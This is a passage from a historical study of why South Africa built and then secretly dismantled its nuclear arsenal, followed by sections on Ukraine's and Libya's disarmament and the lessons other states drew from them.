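South Africa's Atomic Energy Board began work on enrichment in the 1960s, hoping to sell the country's uranium at a higher price. Its scientists devised a method that spins uranium gas mixed with hydrogen inside a fixed tube. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the work in July 1970 and said its purpose was peaceful. The pilot plant stood near Pretoria at Valindaba, a name that means "we don't talk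 about this" in Sotho. According to Stumpf (1995), who headed the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, the plant began full operation in March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

In March 1971 the minister of mines approved research into "peaceful" nuclear explosives. The stated purpose was believable because the United States was studying the same idea and South Africa had a large mining industry. In 1974 Vorster approved the development of an explosive and a site for testing it. Stumpf writes that the project remained officially peaceful until about 1977. But *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) dates the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, and an American intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* dates the start of the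 weapons programme to 1973.

These dates matter for the security explanation because the threats to South Africa grew after 1974. A coup in Portugal that April led to independence the next year for Angola and Mozambique, which as colonies had shielded South Africa from hostile governments to the north. In October 1975 South Africa sent troops into Angola with covert American backing. Congress ended the backing, and Cuban troops arrived to fight on the other side. If Vorster wanted a bomb in 1974, he wanted it before the Cubans came, and his enrichment plant was already under construction. Stumpf's later date fits the security explanation better, but it also suits the agency he ran. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2004) describes a 1975 defence force document that recommended acquiring Jericho missiles armed with nuclear warheads. This counts against Stumpf's date, since at least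 part of the military was thinking about nuclear weapons well before 1977.

### The Kalahari test site

By mid-1977 engineers had drilled two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert while pretending to look for water. They had built a full-size bomb but had no highly enriched uranium for it. They planned a "cold" test with depleted uranium, which would try out the mechanism without a nuclear explosion. Soviet satellites photographed the site in July, and on 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter about it.

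*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of foreign attempts to coerce South Africa, reconstructs what followed. The American ambassador warned the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a test or any further step towards a bomb would have "the most serious consequences for all aspects of our relations". France threatened to withhold fuel from the nuclear power station at Koeberg. Vorster called off the test, and his government promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, but the programme continued. Carter had written on a memorandum that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face, provided there was no test.

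American officials could promise South Korea continued protection if it gave up its reprocessing plant. They had nothing comparable to offer South Africa, which also faced growing punishment over apartheid. South African officials concluded that signing the NPT would not end that punishment. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, explained the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

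Later events strengthened this belief. The UN Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo in November 1977. The United States withheld fuel even from reactors under safeguards, and kept South Africa's payment for one cancelled shipment until 1981. Stumpf thinks these measures destroyed what little influence Washington had over the programme.

The lack of American assurances does not fully explain South Africa's defiance. In May 1981 President Reagan told Pik Botha that he was not demanding majority rule, which temporarily separated the nuclear question from apartheid. Botha still refused to sign the treaty. He said signing would "terminate the speculation" about a South African bomb, and he thought the speculation deterred enemies. He may also have doubted that Reagan could restrain Congress, which did impose broad sanctions over the president's veto in 1986. During the 1980s, South African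 officials also prolonged talks with the IAEA over safeguards, partly because inspectors would have discovered how much foreign technology the country had bought.

### A strategy aimed at Washington

In April 1978 the government approved a strategy with three stages. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States, and perhaps other powers, about them. If nobody came to its aid, it would announce the weapons or explode one underground. P. W. Botha, the defence minister, who became prime minister later that year, expected this to work: "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running."

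South Africa's nuclear strategy was meant to frighten the United States into protecting it during a crisis, whereas most nuclear strategies threaten an enemy. In a September 1988 memorandum, found in the diplomatic archives by van Wyk and Möser (2019, in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*), South Africa's own foreign ministry argued that the plan was flawed because the superpowers would not wait idly for its last stage and might strike first. The ministry added that the bomb had not deterred attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid, and had increased the country's isolation. The strategy never went beyond its first stage.

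In July 1979 Botha approved building seven weapons and gave the work to Armscor, the state arms company. Armscor used the simplest design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start an explosive chain reaction. This design needs a lot of uranium but none of the precisely shaped explosives that compress a plutonium core. NTI, an American research organisation, estimates the yield of each bomb at 10 to 18 kilotons and says a modified Buccaneer bomber could have carried it.

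Armscor finished the first deliverable bomb in December 1982 and completed fewer than one a year after that, because the enrichment plant could not supply uranium faster. A chemical reaction between uranium gas and hydrogen had stopped the plant in August 1979, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Stumpf puts the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years.

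He also denies that South Africa caused the double flash, like that of a nuclear explosion, over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979. He says no South African device contained highly enriched uranium until that November. These dates, if correct, strongly support his denial, but he is the source for them.

In September 1985, as foreign banks were calling in their loans, a cabinet committee met to review the programme. It confirmed the limit of seven bombs and dropped plans to produce plutonium. It also approved 36 million rand for new and improved weapons facilities, and did not consider signing the NPT.

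### De Klerk's decision and the order of events

President P. W. Botha suffered a stroke in January 1989. F. W. de Klerk became leader of the governing National Party the next month and president in September. As a former minister responsible for atomic energy, he had known about the bombs for years. Soon after taking office, he called together a few ministers and officials. Stumpf recalled that de Klerk told them he had two aims: to bring in full democracy, which meant legalising the ANC and releasing its leader Nelson Mandela, and to dismantle the arsenal and join the NPT. De Klerk asked for a study of how to dismantle the bombs and approved its recommendations in November.

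| Date | Abroad | In South African politics | In the nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1988 | South Africa, Angola and Cuba agree on a ceasefire | P. W. Botha is president | South Africa holds talks with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union about the NPT |
| December 1988 | The three countries agree on independence for Namibia and Cuban withdrawal from Angola | | Armscor is still building bombs |
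| January–February 1989 | | Botha has a stroke; de Klerk becomes party leader | |
| September 1989 | | De Klerk becomes president | De Klerk asks for a dismantling study |
| November 1989 | The Berlin Wall falls | | De Klerk approves the end of the programme |
| February 1990 | | De Klerk legalises the ANC and releases Mandela | The enrichment plant closes; de Klerk signs the dismantling order |
| March 1990 | Namibia becomes independent | | |
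| July 1990 | | | Technicians start on the first bomb |
| June–July 1991 | The United States lifts its main sanctions | Parliament repeals central apartheid laws | South Africa finishes dismantling and joins the NPT |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | Formal talks on a new constitution begin | IAEA inspections are under way |
| March 1993 | | Constitutional talks continue | De Klerk reveals the arsenal |
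| April 1994 | | The ANC wins the first democratic election | |

De Klerk asked for the study some weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, so the fall cannot explain his request, though it may have made the November decision easier. The Soviet Union dissolved only after South Africa had dismantled its bombs.

The settlement in Angola and Namibia came early enough to be a cause of the programme's end. But Botha was president when South Africa signed it, and the country built another warhead in 1989. This suggests that the settlement was not enough without a new leader. The evidence is weak because only nine months passed between the agreement and de Klerk's election, and Botha was ill for most of them.

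De Klerk reversed South Africa's nuclear policy immediately after his election. The dates cannot show whether his opening to the ANC caused the nuclear decision, because he announced both aims at the same meeting. He had made the decision three months before he signed the dismantling order, so it means little that he signed it about two weeks after Mandela's release.

### Dismantling in secret

The order to dismantle the bombs, dated 26 February 1990, is available in Afrikaans in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'* (1990). Technicians melted down the uranium and destroyed the bombs' other parts and the blueprints, while a professor of nuclear physics, W. L. Mouton, audited the work. They had largely finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July, and the last uranium from the bombs went back to the Atomic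 Energy Corporation one night in early September.

The government did not intend to admit that it had built nuclear weapons. In a letter of 17 November 1989, quoted in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a foreign ministry official reported the Atomic Energy Corporation's advice. South Africa should admit to enriching weapons-grade uranium, because even three years of cleaning would not remove every trace of it from the plant, but "manufacture of weapons however need never be admitted". De Klerk accepted this plan. After the 1991 Gulf War, South African officials watched UN inspectors destroy Iraq's enrichment equipment and became more afraid of confessing.

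In *Disarming Apartheid* (2024), the historian Robin Möser, who interviewed de Klerk and worked in several countries' archives, explains why South Africa delayed joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to MacKinnon's review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (2025), Möser finds that de Klerk feared a backlash from white conservatives. De Klerk's government also wanted the neighbouring states to sign first, so that it could present accession as a diplomatic victory. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed those states to join in order to bring South Africa in. These findings help explain why South Africa joined in 1991 rather than 1990, but they don't explain why it destroyed its bombs.

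### Reconstructing the uranium accounts

The first inspectors arrived in November 1991. Three of the IAEA officials involved, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, describe comparing the plants' old operating records with the accounts of nuclear material from the same years. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors strike a balance about once a year. In South Africa the IAEA had to reconstruct one going back some twenty years. For the pilot enrichment plant it took this form:

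uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium left over + losses

The depleted uranium made it difficult to account for all the bomb material. South Africa had more than 270 cylinders of it, which together held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. Because depleted uranium is worth very little, the plant's operators had never measured its contents precisely. If it held 600 kg of uranium-235, for example, a 5 per cent measuring error would come to 30 kg. The American analyst Gary Milhollin, quoted in Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*, estimated that six bombs would have required 150 kg of enriched uranium, or 25 kg each. An error of that size could therefore have hidden enough material for a bomb.

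The inspectors spent 21 months matching the records to the declared stocks, and in September 1993 the IAEA's General Conference accepted the result. The agency still had to check the waste drums, because the operators had estimated the uranium in them from averages. Inspectors opened and measured every drum, and in 2010 the agency was finally able to confirm that no significant quantity was missing.

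South Africa declared a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, but inspectors at the first official meeting did not ask what it was for. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf said later. The treaty does not require a new member to describe its past nuclear activities, and the inspectors' job was to check whether all the material was there. After de Klerk's speech in March 1993, the agency added weapons specialists to the team, which compared the records of uranium sent to Armscor with the records of uranium returned. In July, inspectors watched workers make the Kalahari shafts unusable.

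### Why the government gave up its bombs

Sagan had already used the South African case to contrast his models, but the most systematic comparison of explanations is Liberman's *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), which draws on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers. Liberman tested three possible causes of both the building and the dismantling: security, the interests of the organisations involved, and international pressure, whose effect depends on how sensitive a government is to it.

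The timing of South Africa's main decisions fits the security explanation. But the threat was remote, nuclear weapons were of little use against it, and the confusion in South African strategy is hard to explain if security came first. Secrecy gave the nuclear agencies unusual influence, but politicians made the decisive choices both to arm and to disarm. The record also fits an explanation based on economic pressure. Liberman found partial support for all three explanations, but none was clearly the best because their predictions were weak and overlapped.

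**The end of the Soviet and Cuban threat** is the reason de Klerk stressed most, and according to MacKinnon, Möser also gives it the most weight. It explains why the bombs had become unnecessary, but a government can keep weapons it does not need. The programme cost only 20 to 25 million rand a year by the late 1980s, and storing finished bombs would presumably have cost less. The end of the threat probably mattered most for its effect on potential opponents of disarmament. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the changes "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of reasons to keep the weapons.

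The wish to **end isolation and sanctions** could explain why South Africa destroyed its bombs rather than storing them, since it could not honestly join the NPT while it owned them. De Klerk wanted the country to be a respected member of the international community again, but joining the treaty was not enough to achieve this. The American sanctions law set five conditions for lifting its main measures, all concerning apartheid. When South African diplomats met the American, British and Soviet governments in December 1989, they learned that joining the NPT would bring little access to markets or technology while apartheid remained. President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions on the day South Africa joined the treaty, but he did so because de Klerk had met the political conditions. Joining did help South Africa resume nuclear trade and regain its place in the IAEA. Sanctions therefore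 best explain the nuclear decision as part of a larger plan to end the country's isolation, mainly through political reform.

The third explanation is **fear of leaving the bombs to a successor government** led by the ANC. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats the end of apartheid as the main cause of disarmament and says racist leaders did not want to hand the arsenal to Mandela. De Klerk denied this motive, according to The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons*. MacKinnon reports that Möser found no support for it in the archives or in his interviews.

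That is hard to reconcile with the evidence in Möser's own earlier article with van Wyk. They cite the letter of November 1989 as evidence that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT quickly in case the ANC took power. They also quote Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, who later called the prospect of the ANC inheriting the weapons "an important reason" for dismantling them. In Stumpf's milder version, de Klerk did not expect the ANC to behave irresponsibly but thought that a transfer of bombs would complicate an already difficult transfer of power. The evidence shows that the worry existed near the top of the government, but not that de Klerk shared it.

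The government destroyed the weapons and the designs but kept the uranium, the hardest part to replace, in the country under safeguards, which also raises doubts about how strong this fear was. ANC governments have refused American requests to give the uranium up, and NTI says that South Africa still had about 185 pounds (84 kg) in 2015. That is enough for three bombs at 25 kg each.

There is less evidence for **acceptance of the non-proliferation norm**. De Klerk said long afterwards that he had thought it "unspeakable" to destroy a city in a neighbouring country. But the arsenal grew while he was a minister who knew about it, and according to van Wyk and Möser, he sat on the cabinet committee that planned the weapons' manufacture. He may have objected privately, or found it easier to act on his objections once he was president. The foreign ministry's 1988 memorandum is better evidence of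 the norm, because its writer did not expect the public to read it. It mentions moral and religious problems with using the bomb and argues that South Africa would gain more pride from international respect than from nuclear weapons. But it also makes practical points about cost, isolation and the danger of attack.

South Africa became a leading supporter of the NPT and helped persuade the treaty's members to make it permanent in 1995. By then the ANC, which had opposed nuclear weapons, was in power, so this diplomacy is weak evidence of why the previous government disarmed.

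### How far to trust de Klerk

The IAEA concluded that all the enriched uranium supplied to Armscor had been returned before the safeguards agreement took effect, which supports de Klerk's statement in his 1993 speech that no bombs remained.

De Klerk was less reliable about the disclosure. He called it voluntary and said South Africa had followed a policy of transparency since joining the NPT, but his government had planned never to admit making the weapons. *South Africa comes clean*, published soon after the speech, says he was responding to charges by the ANC and American officials that South Africa might have hidden bomb components. He partly admitted this when he complained that the allegations were taking on "the dimensions of a campaign".

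De Klerk's claim that South Africa never cooperated with another country on nuclear weapons is also doubtful. Liberman's 2004 article finds that the defence force document supports earlier accounts of an Israeli offer to sell Jericho missiles, and makes it more credible that Israel also offered warheads. Evidence of an offer does not disprove his narrower statement that South Africa acquired no weapons technology or materials from abroad.

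His omissions may matter more than these errors. In the nuclear part of the speech, he did not mention apartheid or the coming transfer of power, though he was negotiating it at the time. Stumpf, an official of the same government, wrote more frankly two years later that the country's security had worsened mainly because of its own racial policies.

It is harder to establish why South Africa gave up its bombs because records were destroyed. The dismantling project was supposed to destroy all documents about the programme, not only the blueprints. In 1992 de Klerk also authorised the intelligence service to burn 44 tonnes of incriminating material, according to a book review in The Round Table, a Commonwealth journal. Some important papers survived, but much of what is known about the meetings of September and November 1989 comes from the men who attended them, who had reason to present the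 decision as statesmanship. MacKinnon faults Möser for making little use of ANC sources, which might show what de Klerk's government told its successors about the bombs, and when, though not what de Klerk said in private.

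## Ukraine and Libya, and what happened to them afterwards, 1990–2026

South Africa destroyed bombs that it had built and could have used. Ukraine gave up several thousand warheads in the 1990s, but it had inherited them from the Soviet Union, and leaders in Moscow controlled their launch. In 2003, Libya gave up a programme that had never produced a bomb. Russia later invaded Ukraine, and NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Many people have concluded that disarming is dangerous for a state.

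### What Ukraine held in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. There were also 44 long-range bombers, with roughly 600 to 1,100 nuclear cruise missiles, and at least 2,600 tactical weapons such as artillery shells and mines.

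Ukraine could not fire any of the long-range missiles. Agreements among the former republics that December gave the authority to launch to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the republics' joint forces. The two men were supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line. A month later, Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had secretly decreed he could skip the consultation in an emergency.

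In April 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, claimed "administrative control" of the missile forces. In practice the troops had to swear loyalty to Ukraine, but their launch orders would still come from Moscow. Kravchuk also wanted to be able to block a launch, but a Ukrainian designer of guidance systems told him this needed Russian consent. Kravchuk settled for exchanging codes with the general who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. This would have worked only if the general chose to call Kravchuk before obeying a launch order from Moscow.

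It is less clear who held the warheads themselves. According to Euromaidan Press' *Was Ukraine’s nuclear disarmament a blunder?*, the Russian military had custody of them all along. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command whom Sinovets and Budjeryn cite, thought the Ukrainian air force effectively held the bombers and their cruise missiles.

### From the 1990 declaration to the last warhead

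Ukraine first renounced nuclear weapons while it was still a Soviet republic. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that included a promise not to accept, make or acquire them. The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Another reason, for Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the clause, was that Moscow ran the nuclear forces in Ukraine, and he did not think the country could become fully independent while they stayed. Budjeryn's *Looking Back* recounts that Ukraine also tried to join the NPT that year, but Moscow prevented it.

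After independence, some of the nationalists behind the clause began to see the weapons as insurance against Russia, whose politicians were disputing Ukraine's right to Crimea and to a share of the Black Sea Fleet. In February 1992 Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, complaining that Ukraine could not check whether the Russians were destroying them. He resumed the transfers in April, when Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainians observe the destruction, and the last tactical weapons left in May.

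On 21 May the Russian parliament declared that the Soviet Union had acted illegally when it transferred Crimea to Ukraine in 1954. Two days later, in Lisbon, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol that made them parties to START, the 1991 treaty cutting American and Soviet strategic weapons. In return they promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".

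Meanwhile, Ukrainian public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to 36 per cent in March 1993 and as much as 45 per cent that summer, according to polls that Sagan cites. The security explanation predicts such a rise when a nuclear-armed neighbour makes territorial claims, but it does not predict that the government would then negotiate what it would get in return for giving the weapons up.

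The foreign ministry argued that Ukraine, as an equal successor to the Soviet Union, owned the weapons. It did not ask to control them, but it wanted security guarantees and payment for the uranium in the warheads. Yuriy Kostenko, a minister who led the Rada's working group on the treaties, went further and proposed keeping the 46 Ukrainian-built SS-24 missiles until they wore out. In November 1993 the Rada ratified START on terms that would have removed only 42 per cent of the warheads and 36 per cent of the missiles, and it rejected Ukraine's promise to join the NPT.

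The Clinton administration was annoyed but improved its offer. In January 1994 Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed that Ukraine would receive fuel for its power reactors in exchange for the highly enriched uranium in its warheads. The United States paid for this indirectly by buying diluted Russian bomb uranium for American power stations. Ukraine eventually received more than $1 billion in fuel and cancelled energy debts. The Rada withdrew its conditions in February and voted to join the NPT in November. By then the president was Leonid Kuchma, a former director of the factory that built the SS-24s. A simple domestic-politics explanation would have predicted that he would defend the missiles.

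On 5 December 1994 Kuchma signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also repeated the assurances about nuclear attack that they give to all non-nuclear members of the NPT.

Ukraine had asked for guarantees like those of NATO members but got assurances, which, whether or not they were legally binding, did not oblige anyone to defend it or to punish an attacker. The historian Mariana Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022), in the interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that most of the clauses came from the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and that they were not legally binding. In a later interview with Pankieiev, *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum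 are legally binding*, she seems to have changed her mind about their legal status.

Ukraine's leaders understood this. One of them said after the signing that if Russia went into Crimea the next day, "no one will even raise an eyebrow". Budjeryn attributes the remark to Kuchma, while Euromaidan Press attributes it to Kravchuk. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

Belarus never claimed the weapons on its soil, and Kazakhstan gave up its own after some hesitation. Both received similar memoranda, according to The National Interest's *How Russia Is Undermining the Non-Proliferation Regime*. American officials had dealt with the three countries together. An exception for Ukraine would have given Kazakhstan a reason to ask for one too. Iranian and other Middle Eastern visitors were already going to Almaty to propose nuclear cooperation.

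### How much the treaty mattered

Sagan considers Ukraine the best example of a state that gave up nuclear weapons because of a norm, and he contrasts it with France. In the 1950s French leaders wanted a bomb partly to show that France was still a great power. By 1993 the states most recently suspected of seeking one were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and Ukrainian officials argued that renouncing their weapons would do more for their country's standing than keeping them. Sagan credits this change to the NPT, which in his view had made a nuclear arsenal a sign of deviance rather than prestige.

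To support this, he argues that without the treaty, a Ukraine that kept its weapons would have been in the company of France and China instead of Iraq and North Korea. Western governments would have found it harder to threaten sanctions together, because some would probably have refused to take part. And Ukrainians would have seen American money for dismantling missiles as a crass purchase of their weapons rather than as help in keeping an international promise.

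Ukraine would arguably have disarmed anyway. It did not control the weapons. Its economy was collapsing, and it relied on Russian fuel for the nuclear power stations that supplied about 30 per cent of its energy. Western governments warned that taking control of the arsenal would bring isolation and sanctions, and that Ukraine might lose their diplomatic recognition.

Sagan accepts that economic pressure was critical, so the disagreement is about whether the pressure would have worked without the treaty. It probably would have. In 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature, the United States threatened to withdraw its troops from West Germany, and West Germany gave way. Ukraine depended most on the United States and Russia, and both had their own reasons for wanting Russia to be the only nuclear successor. But the treaty made them less willing to compromise. It was due for renewal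 in 1995, and they presented Ukraine's disarmament as vital to the treaty's survival, according to a review of Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* in The Strategy Bridge.

The evidence on prestige is mixed. In February 1993 the foreign ministry, which favoured disarmament, sent the Rada's leaders a list of advantages and disadvantages of keeping the weapons. It counted membership of the "nuclear club" as an advantage, so the bomb still carried some prestige in Kyiv. But even most of the politicians who wanted to keep some missiles said they wanted them only temporarily. Ukraine's poverty and lack of control over the weapons do not explain why they were so apologetic. Sagan attributes this to the 1990 declaration, which had put the burden of justification on anyone who wanted to go back on it.

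Another explanation, from Sinovets and Budjeryn, is that hardly anyone in the Ukrainian leadership thought of the weapons as a deterrent. The committee on disarmament considered keeping long-range missiles with conventional warheads, but its members could not accept threatening a city or a nuclear power station with them. The chief of the general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, said that nobody ever asked his officers for a plan to take control of the arsenal. General Volodymyr Tolubko, the one prominent advocate of deterrence, wanted to operate the missiles jointly with Russia, even though Russia was the country everyone else was worried about.

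This finding is striking, but much of the record is still secret, and several of the witnesses were recalling events more than twenty years later. Members of the Rada also showed some interest in deterrence. Someone gave them a translated article by the American scholar John Mearsheimer, who thought Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, and a rebuttal to it. They asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of the rebuttal.

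### Libya's bargain of 2003

Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 and spent much of the next three decades secretly trying to get a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that the programme failed "over and over again". Libya later bought centrifuge technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In late 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the programme was still in its very early stages. His "gut feeling" was that Libya had been three to seven years from a weapon.

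On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks, the American and British governments announced that Libya would dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* adds that Libya agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 300 km, admit inspectors at once and disclose what it knew about the nuclear black market. In January 2004, American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee. Cirincione and Prasad's *One Year Later in Libya* (2004) reported that, within a year, foreign officials had inspected ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites and removed or destroyed all the key components. It called Libya a model of how to change a regime's behaviour without changing the regime.

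People who credit the invasion of Iraq with Libya's disarmament can cite the timing. Gaddafi's envoys approached the American and British governments in March 2003, days before the invasion began. A former Libyan foreign minister, Abdel Rahman Shalgham, also recalled a 2001 message in which President George W. Bush told Gaddafi to get rid of his weapons or the United States would destroy them.

But Libya had shown interest in a deal before the invasion of Iraq. The former American diplomat Martin Indyk wrote in 2004 that in secret talks in 1999, during Bill Clinton's presidency, Libyan officials had offered to give up their weapons programmes. Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's research, describes Libyan reviews of the costs and benefits of a bomb that began in the late 1980s. Officials came to see nuclear weapons as a "passive deterrent unable to yield positive results". Gaddafi also needed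 foreign investment and markets, which sanctions denied him. Ray Takeyh, in a Center for American Progress analysis responding to the claims about Iraq, credits containment, sanctions and diplomacy.

In October 2003 Western officials seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. The seizure made it much harder for Gaddafi to hide the programme while he negotiated, so it may have hastened the announcement, but the talks had begun seven months earlier.

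*They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British attempts to coerce Libya, argues that threats alone were not enough because Gaddafi had nothing to gain by complying as long as Washington wanted to remove him. A deal became possible only when the United States dropped that aim, and it then had to convince him that it would leave him alone if he disarmed. American officials had also paired a threat with a promise in South Korea. The invasion of Iraq probably made the threat more believable and sped up a bargain that Gaddafi had wanted for some years. He also gave up little in the bargain, since his programme did not work.

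Gaddafi soon thought he had received too little in return for giving up Libya's nuclear weapons programme. In 2009 he delayed a shipment of enriched uranium out of Libya, partly because the United States was slow to normalise relations.

### Whether a bomb would have saved them

In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising against him, and in October rebels killed him. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and stirred up a war in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine requested the consultation provided for in the Budapest Memorandum, and the American and British foreign ministers came to Paris on 5 March to hold it. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine.

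A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) draws the usual lesson, that security comes from power and that for many countries power means nuclear weapons. The two cases support this lesson only if Ukraine and Libya could have acquired a usable deterrent. Other governments may act on it even if neither country could have done so.

Ukraine could probably have taken control of some of its missiles within six to eighteen months, according to estimates from the time. It would then have had trouble aiming them at Russia, because Soviet engineers had designed them to reach the United States. The SS-24s could not hit anything closer than 2,700 km, which ruled out Moscow. But the Soviet military had tested the older SS-19 at about 1,000 km, roughly the distance from its Ukrainian base to Moscow, according to a paper by Budjeryn and Sinovets. Budjeryn therefore overstated the limits when she told Giacomo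 that the inherited missiles could have threatened only places like Vladivostok. Still, the SS-19s used highly toxic fuel and were due to wear out in 1998.

The cruise missiles had suitable ranges. Blair dismissed their coded locks as "just gimmicks designed to buy time", though the Russian military had disabled the missiles' targeting systems early on.

Keeping a deterrent for decades would have been harder. Ukraine had no enrichment plant, no warhead factory and no early-warning system. In 1993 its space agency estimated that guidance systems for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. That was a huge sum for a country with hyperinflation, but Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that Ukraine had a better start than Pakistan or North Korea, both of which built nuclear weapons.

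Rublee (2015), in *Fantasy counterfactual*, says that the idea of a nuclear-armed Ukraine "groans under the weight of its technical, political and strategic assumptions". The technical assumptions look the least far-fetched. Politically, Ukraine would have spent the first year or more trying to gain control of weapons it could not yet use, while Russia watched and Western governments cut it off. Euromaidan Press suggests that Ukraine might then have lost Crimea, and possibly the Donbas region in the east, much sooner. A Ukraine that kept the weapons would have had to survive the 1990s poorer and more isolated, which people who regret giving them up tend to overlook when they imagine the Ukraine of 2014 or 2022 with nuclear weapons.

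Libya had even less of a nuclear capability to keep than Ukraine. By ElBaradei's guess, Gaddafi would have had a bomb between 2006 and 2010, before the 2011 uprising, but the programme's record suggests it would have taken longer. Braut-Hegghammer thinks foreign states would have been much more reluctant to bomb Libya then if it had been nuclear-armed. But a bomb would not have helped Gaddafi much against the Libyans rebelling against him.

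### What others have concluded

Some governments say disarming is dangerous. After the bombing of Libya began, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi, who had surrendered his nuclear programme, with Iran, which had expanded its own. North Korea called the Libyan deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency said, in a statement quoted by the Stimson Center, that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

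It is harder to show that the lesson changed what North Korea or Iran did. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell, and Iran had by then been enriching uranium for years. Both had an obvious reason to cite the lesson, since it justified what they were already doing. What happened to Libya and Ukraine is more likely to affect future negotiations. Budjeryn asked in 2022 what anyone could now promise North Korea in exchange for its weapons, since assurances like those given in Budapest had lost much of their value. NTI says more cautiously that the invasion of Ukraine is "potentially fueling demand" for nuclear weapons among vulnerable countries.

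Regret over giving up nuclear weapons is widespread in Ukraine, but the government has not acted on it. Members of the Rada proposed leaving the NPT in 2014, but Ukraine stayed in. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance, then explained that he was asking for NATO membership, not planning a bomb. The same month, the German newspaper *Bild* quoted an unnamed Ukrainian official saying the country could build a bomb within weeks. Rubryka reports that one Ukrainian official called such stories "fiction" and that a presidential adviser compared them to Russian propaganda. That timeline is hard to believe because Ukraine has no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

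Ukrainians' support for restoring nuclear weapons depends on the conditions that pollsters attach. *Opinions and Views of the Population of Ukraine* (2025), a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology survey from December 2024, included questions on the subject. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two-thirds of Ukrainians support restoring country's nuclear arsenal* (2024) reports that 73 per cent were in favour and 20 per cent against. When the interviewers added that Ukraine would lose Western support and face sanctions, which is close to what Western governments warned of in 1993, support fell to 46 per cent, with 44 per cent against. It was 58 per cent if Ukraine had the resources to hold out until the weapons were ready, according to UNN's *Poll*.

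The New Europe Center, a research group in Kyiv, asks people to choose the best guarantee of Ukraine's security. In November 2024, 31.3 per cent chose nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear weapons better than NATO, Ukrainians now think* (Euromaidan Press, 2024). *Ukrainians' trust in NATO membership as security guarantee drops, poll shows* (Fornusek, 2025) reports that the figure was 31.1 per cent a year later. Over the same year, the share choosing NATO membership fell from 29.3 to 19.4 per cent, so those who stopped choosing NATO do not seem to have switched to nuclear weapons.

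## Theories of coalitions, leaders and norms, 1994–2009

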